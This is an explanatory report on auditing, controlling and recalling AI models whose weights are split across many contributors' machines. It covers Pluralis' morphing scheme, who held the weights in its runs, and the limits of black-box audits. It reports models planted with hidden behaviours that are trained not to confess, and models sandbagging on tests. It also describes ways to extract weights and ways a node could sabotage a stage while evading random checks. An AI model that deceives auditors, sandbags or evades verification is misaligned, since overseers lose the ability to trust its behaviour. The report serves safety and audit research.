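# Safety oversight, auditing and recall of AI models whose weights no single party holds

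## How a model can be trained and run when no one holds all its weights

Most safety work on an AI model assumes that someone has a complete copy of it. The developer keeps a copy on its own servers or publishes one for download, and whoever holds it can test the model, look inside it, retrain it or stop running it. In recent years researchers have developed ways for many computers with different owners to train and run a model together over the internet, with each computer holding one part. The company Pluralis Research has published a design for such a system that aims to prevent any participant from ever putting the parts together. What auditing, repair, shutdown and recall could mean for such a model depends on how the parts fit together and how well the design prevents anyone from collecting them all.

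A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It does this through layers of arithmetic, using learned numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. Each layer multiplies its input by its own weights, applies a few further operations and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed until someone changes them. Training sets the weights. In a forward pass, the network predicts a batch of text, and software measures the error. A backward pass then works through the layers in reverse to compute the gradients, which show how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. A procedure called the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Inference is the ordinary use of the finished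 model and involves only forward passes.

Anyone who has all the weights and a description of how the layers connect has the model. Materializing a model means assembling a complete, working set of its weights in one party's possession.

### Whole copies or stages

Developers spread training over many machines in two main ways, and only one of them splits up the weights. The other, data parallelism, gives every participant a full copy of the model. Each machine trains its copy on its own share of the text and regularly combines its changes with those from the other machines. Most training over the internet still works this way, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Subspace Networks* (2025), a paper on training over slow connections, points out that this method limits the model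 to what a single participant's machine can hold in memory.

In pipeline parallelism, the developer divides the model's layers into S consecutive blocks, called stages, and places each on a different machine, or node. Text enters at the first stage, each later stage takes the previous stage's activations as input, and the last stage produces the prediction. In training, gradients then travel back through the stages in reverse order. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a working system of this kind in *Agora*. Coordinating programs that hold no weights carry the activations from one stage to the next, and each node that holds weights has information only about its own stage. The stages exchange activations and their gradients, but never weights.

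If each stage ran on only one machine, the model would stop whenever an owner switched off a computer. A run therefore keeps R replicas of each stage on different nodes, which makes R × S places to fill. Replicas of the same stage share the incoming work, so extra replicas also add speed. During training, they periodically average their weights to stay similar. The people and organisations who supply the nodes are called contributors, and one contributor may supply several nodes.

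Traffic between stages was long the main obstacle because home connections are far slower than datacenter cabling. Avraham and colleagues credit the compression method from *Subspace Networks* with cutting that traffic about a hundredfold. The earlier paper used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers split across four regions, and the result was on a par with training over datacenter-grade connections.

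### Why stages alone do not protect the weights

A node with one stage out of seven has little use for it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pluralis that first appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes how an attacker could collect all the stages over many rounds. In each round, the attacker supplies a few nodes, saves whatever stage each one receives, leaves, and comes back under a new identity in the hope of getting a different stage. Early in training, the saved stages would soon be out of date because the weights are still changing quickly. A finished model in service does not change, so a stage saved in January still works with one saved in June.

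Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that contributors will lend expensive hardware at scale only if they can earn from the model's later use. That income disappears once any participant can copy the weights and serve the model independently. If the weights never leave the network, the network can charge for access and share the revenue, which Long (2025) presents in *A Third Path* as the way to make open development pay.

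The proposed method is an unextractable protocol model, which many parties train and serve in stages. The code and training data can be public, but the design aims to stop any party from assembling the full set of weights. It does this by periodically changing the weights, which Long and colleagues call a morphing step. They acknowledge that keeping the full set from being assembled also obstructs safety evaluation.

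### One morphing step

Take the boundary between two neighbouring stages. The earlier stage ends by multiplying its activations h by a weight matrix V, and the later stage begins by multiplying whatever arrives by a weight matrix U, so that together they compute hVU. At a morphing step the earlier side generates a random invertible matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹ and sends the pair across the boundary. The earlier stage replaces V with VT, and the later stage replaces U with T⁻¹U. Both sides then delete T and T⁻¹. From now on the two stages compute

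hVT · T⁻¹U = hVU,

which is what they computed before, so a user of the model notices nothing. The weights on both sides have changed, however, and so has the numerical form of the activations that cross between them.

An example with single numbers shows why this defeats an attacker who collects pieces over time. Let V be 3 and U be 4, so that the pair multiplies its input by 12. A morphing step with T = 2 changes them to 6 and 2, and another with T = 5 changes those to 30 and 0.4. The product is 12 every time. But an attacker who saved the 6 after the first step and the 0.4 after the second has a pair that multiplies by 2.4, and can't infer the missing factor of 5 from either number.

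In a real model the missing factor is a "bridge matrix", the product of all the Ts applied at that boundary between the times the two parts were saved. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has activations 2,048 numbers wide, so its bridge matrix has about 4.2 million entries. A node learns the T of any step it takes part in, which is enough to join two parts saved one step apart. New nodes must therefore wait two steps before they receive a stage, or one minute if the network morphs every 30 seconds.

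Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, need extra matrices for two of their components. The first is normalization, which rescales the activations between multiplications. Long and colleagues add a matrix there so that the rescaling comes out the same after a morph. The second is the skip connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. A skip connection has no weights that could absorb T, so the design gives it a matrix that absorbs the transforms from both ends of the stage.

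That takes some memory but strengthens the defence considerably. In a network without skip connections, some weights in a stage depend only on the boundary before it and others only on the boundary after it, so an attacker can match neighbouring stages one pair at a time, even if each pair comes from a different week. With skip connections, the attacker has to align every stage to the same point in time.

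### The chance of collecting every stage

How much this buys is a question of probability. Let p be the attacker's share of all available nodes, and let T from here on count time steps instead of naming a matrix. Long and colleagues assume that the network fills places at random, from a pool of nodes much larger than the R × S places. Without morphing, the attacker has a chance of about pR of seeing a given stage in a given step, about pRT of seeing it at some point in T steps, and so about

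(pRT)^S

of seeing all S stages. The approximation holds while pRT is well below 1. With morphing, all the stages must fall within three consecutive steps, because the attacker can bridge one step in either direction from the middle one. The chance for one stage in such a window is about 3pR, and T steps contain T − 2 windows, which gives

(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

Waiting longer now helps the attacker only in proportion to the time spent. Without morphing, the time enters to the power S.

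Long and colleagues give no numerical example, so the figures here are calculated from their formulas. Suppose the attacker has one node in a thousand (p = 0.001), the network keeps ten replicas of each of seven stages, and the model runs for a million steps of 30 seconds, about 347 days. With morphing, 3pR is 0.03 and its seventh power is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹, so over a million windows the attacker's chance of success is roughly 2 in 100,000. Without morphing, pRT is 10,000 and the approximation breaks down. The exact expression, [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S, gives a chance indistinguishable from 1. It passes 99.9% within the first thousand steps, a little over eight hours.

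The attacker's chance of success depends heavily on its share of the nodes. Under the exact version of the morphing formula, the same attacker with 1% of the nodes instead of 0.1% would have about an 80% chance of succeeding within a week. Doubling the replicas from ten to twenty, which an operator might do for reliability, raises the original 2 in 100,000 chance more than a hundredfold. Adding stages greatly reduces the chance, and at 32 stages even the attacker with 1% of the nodes has practically none.

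For models split into 10 to 100 stages, Long and colleagues suggest that the danger of extraction stays small, even over very long periods, while 3pR is below about 0.2. That threshold is too high for seven stages, the number Avraham and colleagues report for the public run, because extraction within a million steps is nearly certain at 3pR = 0.2.

These estimates are rough and err in both directions. The formulas treat every step as a fresh random draw, but the proposed network would keep each node in the stage it first received and give vacant places to whoever has waited longest, and both rules slow an attacker down. However, the formulas count only the attacker's bridges between adjacent steps. A node that stayed in place for a month and secretly kept every T could bridge its own boundaries across the whole month. This follows from the definition of the morphing step, though Long and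 colleagues do not analyse it. The scheme depends on contributors' software deleting T on their own machines.

### What the experiments found

A morphing step doesn't change the model's output in exact arithmetic, but computers round every multiplication, and thousands of rounding errors might add up. Long and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They applied up to 10,000 morphing steps in a row and compared the predictions with those of the original models on a standard set of Wikipedia text. In 32-bit arithmetic, the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. In the commonly used 16-bit formats, the errors grew until the models were useless. All formats stayed stable when the team kept a high-precision copy of the weights on disk, applied each T to that copy, and loaded a rounded version for use.

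Ten thousand steps of 30 seconds each add up to about three and a half days of service, much less than the year in the example above. However, the error analysis gives no particular reason to expect a late collapse. The main experiments used orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, and for these the error bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

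The overhead looks modest. Long and colleagues report that a morph every 30 seconds added about 3% to latency, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to processor memory use when running Llama 3.2 1B on one Nvidia A100 processor. In training, a morph every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to memory use.

They also checked that a model can learn while its weights keep changing form, by training GPT-2, an older OpenAI architecture, at three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. With orthogonal matrices, the final loss (prediction error on unseen text) stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training at every size. Training went much worse with matrices that stretched strongly, which raised the largest model's loss from 3.16 to 5.13.

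In practice, morphing limits the choice of optimizer. AdamW, a very common optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to carry that average through a morph. The experiments therefore used a different optimizer, Muon. Avraham and colleagues describe morphing as an extension of their system and trained their public model with AdamW, so that run almost certainly did not use morphing.

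### Repairing parts that do not fit

An attacker with copies of every stage from different moments can still try to make them fit together by further training. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B. They treated each transformer layer as a stage, morphed the boundaries so that no two neighbouring layers matched, stitched the layers together and fine-tuned the result on web text. The stitched model started with a perplexity above 60,000, comparable to random weights. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch. For a perplexity of 17, the figure was roughly 80%. They judge that needing even a tenth of the original training computation would very likely put a large model beyond the reach of individual attackers and coalitions.

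A model split into stages of several layers each should take less than the 60% to repair, though nobody has published how much less. Every layer boundary in the test was mismatched, whereas a model with 32 layers in seven stages has only six boundaries to repair, because the layers inside each stage still fit one another. Long and colleagues mention that with only a few mismatched boundaries, the best learning rate was close to the one for ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the repair is easier. They don't report trying to freeze the collected stages and train only the bridge matrices, even though their algebra implies that one correct matrix per boundary would restore the model.

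A more direct attack compares the activations produced when the same input passes a boundary at two different times. The two sets differ by exactly the bridge matrix, so an attacker with enough of them can solve for it. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because inputs go to replicas at random and the network can screen for nodes that send out suspicious activations. Their argument seems weaker for a model open to the public, because an attacker who is also a customer can submit the same prompts on two different days and wait for some of them to reach the right nodes, a case they do not discuss.

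Long and colleagues ran all their experiments as simulations on a single machine, so the overheads may differ on a real network with delays and dropouts. They did not test side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use. They also assume secure communication between nodes, a working method for checking each node's contribution, and an honest majority of participants. With seven stages and ten replicas, however, the formulas require much more than a majority to be honest, because the attacker who succeeded within a week had only 1% of the nodes.

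## Who holds and controls what in the runs carried out so far

A company that trains a model in its own datacenter has a complete copy of the weights. With that copy, it can inspect the model by reading its weights and recording its activations, modify it by training it further, decide who else may work on it, and stop running it. People tend to call all of this "holding the weights", but when a model is split into stages, possession of the weights and these other powers can belong to different parties.

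Avraham and colleagues' account of Pluralis-8B, Pluralis' largest run by computation, shows that the company possessed the full weights. It also had the other four powers, though it shared some of them with contributors. Avraham and colleagues nevertheless write that no single party ever possesses the full weights in Agora, the company's training system.

### The three Pluralis runs

Pluralis has carried out three public runs, according to *What is Agora?*, its introduction to the system. The Node0-7.5B run, in September 2025, processed 36.6 billion tokens. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 graphics processors (GPUs) took part.

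Pluralis-8B, the seven-stage run mentioned earlier, lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of educational web text (the company's list of runs gives 531.8 billion). In total, 330 contributor nodes took part, but never many more than 60 at once.

Pluralis-13B followed in September 2026 and processed 62.4 billion tokens. Pluralis describes it as a test of changes to the system. As of November 2026, Pluralis listed only one technical report, on Agora, so most of the evidence about who held what comes from Pluralis-8B.

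### Who had a full copy

Contributors to Pluralis-8B could join only the five middle stages, which held four layers each. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, of six layers each, entirely on its own machines, with 8 nodes on the first and 16 on the last. It also kept four nodes in every middle stage. Together, these 44 nodes held every stage of the model throughout the run. The claim that nobody possesses the full weights is therefore true of each machine but not of Pluralis. Avraham and colleagues concede later in the same report that the run "was not decentralized" and depended on specific Pluralis nodes.

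Pluralis also had a second set of weights. Every 500 training steps, its nodes saved a checkpoint (a copy of the current weights) of each stage to cloud storage that the company managed, and new contributors loaded their stage from there. Joining the seven checkpoints into one model takes some care because each stage counts its own steps, and by the end the counts differed by up to 540 out of 60,000. Snewin describes solving this for Node0 by matching the checkpoints by clock time instead of step number. Snewin adds that the team wanted to move checkpoints into ordinary training software for fine-tuning and evaluation, which would mean materializing the model.

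Avraham and colleagues do not say whether anyone did this with Pluralis-8B. They also do not say whether morphing was on, though the choice of optimizer makes it very unlikely. Morphing would have made little difference to Pluralis anyway, because a party with a node in every stage can save all the parts at the same time. This follows from the definition of a morphing step, so an operator that wants to be unable to assemble its own model has to give up at least one stage completely.

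Contributors, by contrast, could collect at most the five middle stages, or 20 of the model's 32 layers. Collecting all five may have been fairly easy. Pluralis sends each newcomer a link to the checkpoint of its assigned stage, and 106 of the 208 clients that got into the run (counted by internet address) came back later, when they might have received another stage. By November 2026, the startup sequence in Pluralis' *Running Agora* had nodes download their weights before they were authorized to join. Pluralis' *Advanced*, a guide from the same month, allows five active nodes per account. With the layout of Pluralis-8B, one account could hold all five middle stages at once if each of its nodes were assigned a different one.

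Pluralis' exclusive hold on the two ends of the model was therefore what kept contributors from getting a full copy. Avraham and colleagues link to the code and a dashboard but not to any weights, and they do not say whether Pluralis has released them publicly or will.

### Inspecting the model

Pluralis used its access to the weights to take snapshots from its own nodes every 500 steps and measure how far the replicas of a stage had drifted apart. It could probably see the activations too, because every activation in Pluralis-8B passed through coordinating programs called trainers, which the dashboard of 19 May 2026 labelled "All Pluralis". A contributor could see only the weights of its own stage and the activations that passed through its machine.

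In Pluralis-13B, according to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, each node now sends its activations directly to a node it selects in the next stage, and no separate coordinator drives the process. An operator with no nodes in the run would therefore see much less. Pluralis has not said which stages it ran itself, so it's hard to tell how much less it saw in practice.

The only published evaluation of Pluralis-8B is its training loss, which reached 2.41. The loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a conventional cluster until the reference run ended at step 27,000. Avraham and colleagues say they wanted to show that Agora can match centralized training, and the loss is a reasonable measure of that. However, they report no benchmark scores or safety tests. The dashboard's panel for benchmark results was still empty on 19 May, five days into the run.

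### Modifying the model

Contributors did change the model. Every 20 steps, the replicas of a stage averaged 5% of their weights, so averaging all of them took 400 steps. Each node's weights counted in proportion to how much text it had processed since the previous round. A typical middle stage had four Pluralis nodes and twelve contributor nodes, so contributors could have considerable influence on the result.

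Only Pluralis nodes calculated the averages, though. Contributors sent in their weights and applied whatever correction came back. Avraham and colleagues say this was for reliability, since a contributor that disconnected partway through an average would spoil it for everyone. They do not discuss that Pluralis could also have sent back a correction of its own choosing, and that a contributor who never saw the other replicas would have had no direct way to check it. Pluralis also chose the training text, the learning rate and the software.

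A hostile contributor could also try to change the model by submitting corrupted weights or gradients. In May 2026, Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora still listed defences against such participants as future work, "not yet implemented". The technical report, which came out after the run, describes several precautions: a check that each node runs unmodified software, signed credentials, and the exclusion of identities that misbehave. These mostly control which nodes can join. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no privileged channel to confirm that a node is doing its work once it has joined.

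Snewin had already called Node0's software check weak and wanted to add stage-level verification and training methods that tolerate some dishonest nodes. Pluralis' client guides from November 2026 describe neither. This gap also matters for the unextractable design, because Long and colleagues assume a working method for checking contributions.

### Admitting participants and stopping the run

To join, every node must apply to a single service, the Authorizer, which Pluralis runs. The Authorizer can test whether the node has enough memory, a fast enough connection and genuine software, and whether other nodes can reach it. It then assigns the node to a stage that needs more capacity and issues it a signed credential, which other nodes check before they exchange anything with it. Credentials expire, so Pluralis can expel a node by not renewing its credential.

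The run was permissionless, as Avraham and colleagues call it, in that anyone with suitable hardware could apply without a prior arrangement. But Pluralis set the hardware requirements and the limit of 60 places, and could change both during the run. Of the 612 clients that applied, 208 got in, and 89% of the rejected requests failed because the run was full. These figures give no sign that Pluralis picked contributors for other reasons.

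The low extraction probabilities from Long and colleagues' formulas depend on random placement. They do not apply to an operator that assigns the stages, because it can put its own nodes wherever it likes.

Only Pluralis could stop the run. According to Pluralis' *Fault Tolerance*, losing nodes ends a run only if a stage has none left. Pluralis could have emptied the first stage, and so ended the run, by switching off eight machines. If all the contributors had left at once, Pluralis' four nodes in each middle stage could have continued the run more slowly. A large group of contributors did leave at the same time, around step 40,000. The training loss rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

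### How much of the computing contributors supplied

Avraham and colleagues credit the 330 contributor nodes with the training, "alongside a small set of operator nodes". But on its dashboard of 19 May 2026, Pluralis attributed 92% of the computing power to itself and 8% to contributors.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the date of the dashboard's 8% figure, which describes the opening of the run and shouldn't be quoted for the whole run. Pluralis trained alone for the first 5,000 steps, and the first big wave of contributors arrived on 20 May, with 107 joins in a day. The 8% amounted to about 2,300 trillion operations per second, roughly what six L40S datacenter cards provide.

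The technical report allows a better estimate of Pluralis' share for the stable period between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The nodes had a combined capacity of 39,749 trillion operations per second, 30% of it in the first and last stages, which Pluralis ran. Avraham and colleagues do not divide the capacity of the middle stages between Pluralis and the contributors. Pluralis' nodes in the first and last stages had about 504 trillion operations per second each. If its 20 nodes in the middle stages had the same capacity, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the total. That would leave an average of about 293 trillion operations per second for each of 60 contributor nodes, which is plausible for a mix of home graphics cards and more powerful ones.

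Pluralis' share of capacity probably understates its share of the computation, because the end stages kept their processors busier than the middle stages did. Weighting each stage's capacity by the fraction in use raises the estimate for Pluralis to about 65%, assuming that Pluralis and contributor nodes in the same stage were equally busy. If so, contributors did perhaps a third of the computation, which is a lot for strangers' machines on ordinary internet connections, but the "small set" of 44 nodes did most of it.

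### Runs in which every participant gets a copy

Most other large runs over the internet have used data parallelism, in which each participant holds a full copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a company that organises such runs, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens with DiLoCo, which Epoch AI describes as a form of data parallelism whose nodes synchronize only after many steps. Any participant could therefore keep a working model, inspect it and retrain it privately. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes helped to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further. Many of them generated worked solutions with recent versions of the model, and a node that does this by itself needs all the weights. INTELLECT-3 is not comparable because Prime Intellect trained it in a centralized setting.

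*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely through a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, without being on an approved list. The training method, SparseLoCo, builds on the same approach as DiLoCo, which implies that each participant had a complete copy of the model, possibly spread over several of its own processors. The organisers also shared the model with others. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* announced the first 72B checkpoint during training, and Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, links five models to *Covenant-72B*.

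Every model produced so far in a run with published details has at least one party that holds its full weights. In the replica-based runs, many parties held complete weights, and in the Pluralis-8B run, the operator did.

The runs also differ greatly in size. In the table below, the operation count for Pluralis-8B was measured, and the count for INTELLECT-1 is Epoch AI's estimate. The other counts are calculated from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

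| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations in training | Held by each contributor node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node0-7.5B | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | One stage |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | One stage |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | One stage |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Full copy |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Full copy (inferred from the method) |

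On 29 December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used was growing about 20-fold a year for decentralized runs and about 5-fold for frontier runs, which would close the gap in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted they would. It considered frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but thought decentralized projects were unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade.

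Epoch AI had estimated that the largest decentralized runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B, which appeared later, in March 2026, falls within that range. The runs that split the weights used much less computation than Covenant-72B, about a fifteenth as much for Pluralis-8B and about a hundredth for Pluralis-13B.

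## What an audit needs, and how much can be tested from outside

Long and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on unextractable protocol models that the design, by keeping people from inspecting or disabling the weights, "prevents safety evaluations" and could help someone run a harmful service without fear of takedown or forensic analysis. To address this, they suggest that participants with different interests jointly monitor the model and enforce rules on its use, and that the network continuously log public metrics so that outsiders can validate its safety.

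The admission is a little too strong, because anyone who can send the model a prompt can evaluate it to some extent. But such tests may not amount to a safety audit, which is evidence about a specified model, gathered by someone independent of its builders and operators, that other people can rely on. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines audits more loosely, as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet given standards.

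Continuous public metrics would show how the model scores on known tests and whether the scores change. If an update made the model more willing to help with weapons, a good set of tests would probably reveal it quickly. The metrics would reveal much less about behaviour that the tests do not cover, and anyone who knew the tests and could change the model could tune it to pass them. Joint monitoring would create a conflict of interest, because the participants in Long's scheme share the revenue from the model. Long and colleagues do not say who would choose the tests, or who could publish a bad result over the others' objections. An outside auditor could be independent by buying access, but would see only what a customer sees.

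### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues sort auditors' access into levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, data and records behind the model. The last column of the table below is an inference from the published design, because Long and colleagues describe no arrangements for auditors.

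| Access | What an auditor can do with it | Could an unextractable protocol model offer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Run test sets and search for prompts that cause harmful outputs | Yes, to anyone the network serves |
| Output probabilities | See how close the model came to a different answer; compare versions more precisely | Yes, if the last stage returns them |
| Fine-tuning | Look for abilities that the model does not normally show | Possibly, if nodes in every stage cooperate and keep the auditor's changes separate |
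| Activations and gradients | Study how the model reaches an answer; automate the search for failures | In part: each node sees its own, in a form that changes at every morphing step |
| Weights | All of the above, on the auditor's own machines | One stage at a time |
| Training data, code and records | Trace problems to their source and design better tests | Yes |

Revealing output probabilities carries some risk for the network. Long and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers recovered the last layer of a commercial model from a limited number of queries.

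Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. This seems to suit an unextractable model, which only has to be designed to prevent copying. But someone would have to build a way to run the auditor's programs across all the stages at once, and the auditor would have to trust the values the nodes returned. Otherwise, the holders would have to agree to assemble the model to provide full access.

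They also point out that an auditor with only black-box access who sees a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of it. This problem is greater in a shared network, where several companies could sell access to the same protocol model, some with a filter and some without. A clean result from testing through one company would therefore not carry over to the others.

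### What open data and code can show

An unextractable protocol model's open code and data would give auditors an advantage, since closed developers usually keep their training data and methods secret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models hidden behaviours, in some cases by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. If someone slipped such documents into a public dataset, an auditor could search for them.

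Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, goes further and argues that openness removes the whole risk of poisoned models. Such models behave dangerously in particular situations, either because someone planted the behaviour or because it emerged unnoticed. Long reasons that users of a decentralized model know its design, data mix and algorithms, and any alterations to it.

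However, the public recipe only describes what contributors were supposed to compute. Earlier in the same paper, Long writes that no effective method exists for proving that contributors have done frontier-scale training work correctly. Long instead proposes that contributors deposit money, which they would lose if validators recomputed some of their gradients and found one wrong by more than a set tolerance. Someone could therefore alter the model without the public recipe showing it, either by making small enough changes or by submitting bad gradients that validators don't recompute. The claim that users know of "any alterations" depends on a method of proof that Long says does not exist.

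An auditor could try to check this by retraining the model from the recipe, but that would cost about as much as the original run. It also wouldn't reproduce the same weights, because machines round differently and contributors join and leave at different times. Openness probably protects against crude tampering with the data. It protects much less against a dishonest contributor, and little against harmful behaviour that emerges from data that looks harmless.

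### What deeper access has achieved in experiments

In January 2024, when outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box, Casper and colleagues argued that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying some of them, and that developers who know the tests can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Researchers have since tested the value of deeper access by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams detected a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025.

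Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had been trained not to confess it. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. White-box tools helped with some models but never matched the best black-box ones, and they slightly lowered the success rate on the models most strongly trained against confession. For the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

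This is fairly good news for outside auditors, although the three successful tools need more than a chat window. One has the model continue raw text without a chat format, another has it write the user's next message, and the third fixes the opening words of its answer. A protocol model could easily allow all of this by accepting raw text from auditors at the first stage. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often overlooked useful evidence or followed false leads, so a stronger agent might get more out of the white-box tools.

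*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests how the value of internal tools depends on what a model reveals about itself. The researchers trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some gave none. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that use gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. In a split model, computing those gradients would require a backward pass through every stage.

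The small gains may partly reflect how researchers make their test models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that damaged their general abilities less. One internal tool, which reads a model's provisional word predictions from its intermediate layers, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Internal tools may therefore do better on realistic models than these benchmarks suggest.

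The case for deeper access is stronger when a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and detectors that read activations, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. But training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging, but that is a minor drawback for an auditor who mainly wants to know the most a model can do.

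Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and a few deliberately trained models, too few to estimate error rates. Still, their result suggests that letting auditors fine-tune a temporary version of a protocol model on a few examples could help them a great deal, even if they never saw the weights. Petals, an earlier system for running large models on volunteers' machines, is a partial precedent. According to Long, its users can train small add-ons that change a model's behaviour without changing the shared weights.

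### Is the tested model the one people use?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The results do so only if the auditor tests the same model that users get.

Even when a single company serves a model, an auditor can't be sure which model is answering. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider could advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, perhaps only for some requests. It could also recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. The classifiers they trained to distinguish a compressed model's text from the original's were about 50% accurate, no better than chance. Output probabilities gave better evidence, but many providers restrict access to them.

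Newer tests do better. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes one that needs only 200 requests and less than $0.16 in fees. When a provider answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, the auditor has to run the advertised model locally to calculate how unlikely each answer is under that model, which is impossible if nobody outside the network can have the weights. An auditor could instead save answers during the audit and compare later ones with them, but in the *API-TAIL* experiments, a test of this kind had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

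Splitting a model adds many more places for a substitution. With ten replicas of each of seven stages, a request can take ten million different routes, and an auditor tests only a sample. The owner of one node could save money by running a compressed version of its stage, or could deliberately alter the weights. If the network picks replicas at random, one altered node out of 70 affects 10% of all requests. If 5% of the nodes are altered, about 30% of requests pass through at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁷). The owner of a middle node receives activations instead of text, so they would have more trouble recognising test questions than a dishonest company would, but the owner of a first-stage node can read the prompt.

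Morphing also rules out the usual way to identify a model. The owner of an ordinary model can publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, and anyone with the file can check it against the hash. In a network that morphs every 30 seconds, each stage's hash is out of date by the next morph, even though the model still gives the same answers.

### Checking samples of the work

One remedy is to recompute a random sample of answers. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the checker use the same random seed, which leaves an honest provider little freedom in which words it returns. The method separates a 4-bit compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with no extra overhead for the provider. The checker needs a trusted copy of the model, but *VeriLLM* (2025) has a scheme for decentralized networks that could work one stage at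 a time. Nodes commit to their intermediate results, other nodes recompute some of them at unpredictable positions, and a single honest checker is enough to prove misconduct.

In an unextractable protocol model, replicas of the same stage could check one another, because they already hold the necessary weights. Suppose they recheck 1% of the work and a node cheats on one request in ten. If a check always detects cheating, the node has less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 requests undetected. If its owner instead altered the stage to misbehave on one request in a million, the node would handle about 100 million requests, on average, before a check caught it. Random checks therefore work well against contributors who cut costs, but poorly against rare, targeted sabotage.

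Machines that run the same model correctly can also produce different outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests in which reasoning models' answers diverged across hardware configurations on essentially every problem, usually within the first 100 tokens. One fix slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and still doesn't make different types of GPU produce the same results. A checker can avoid much of the problem by starting from the same activations and accepting small differences, but someone altering the model can then hide changes within that tolerance.

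If all the replicas loaded their stage from the same altered checkpoint, they would agree with each other and every check would succeed. Somebody still has to confirm that the weights in service are the ones the auditor tested.

### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

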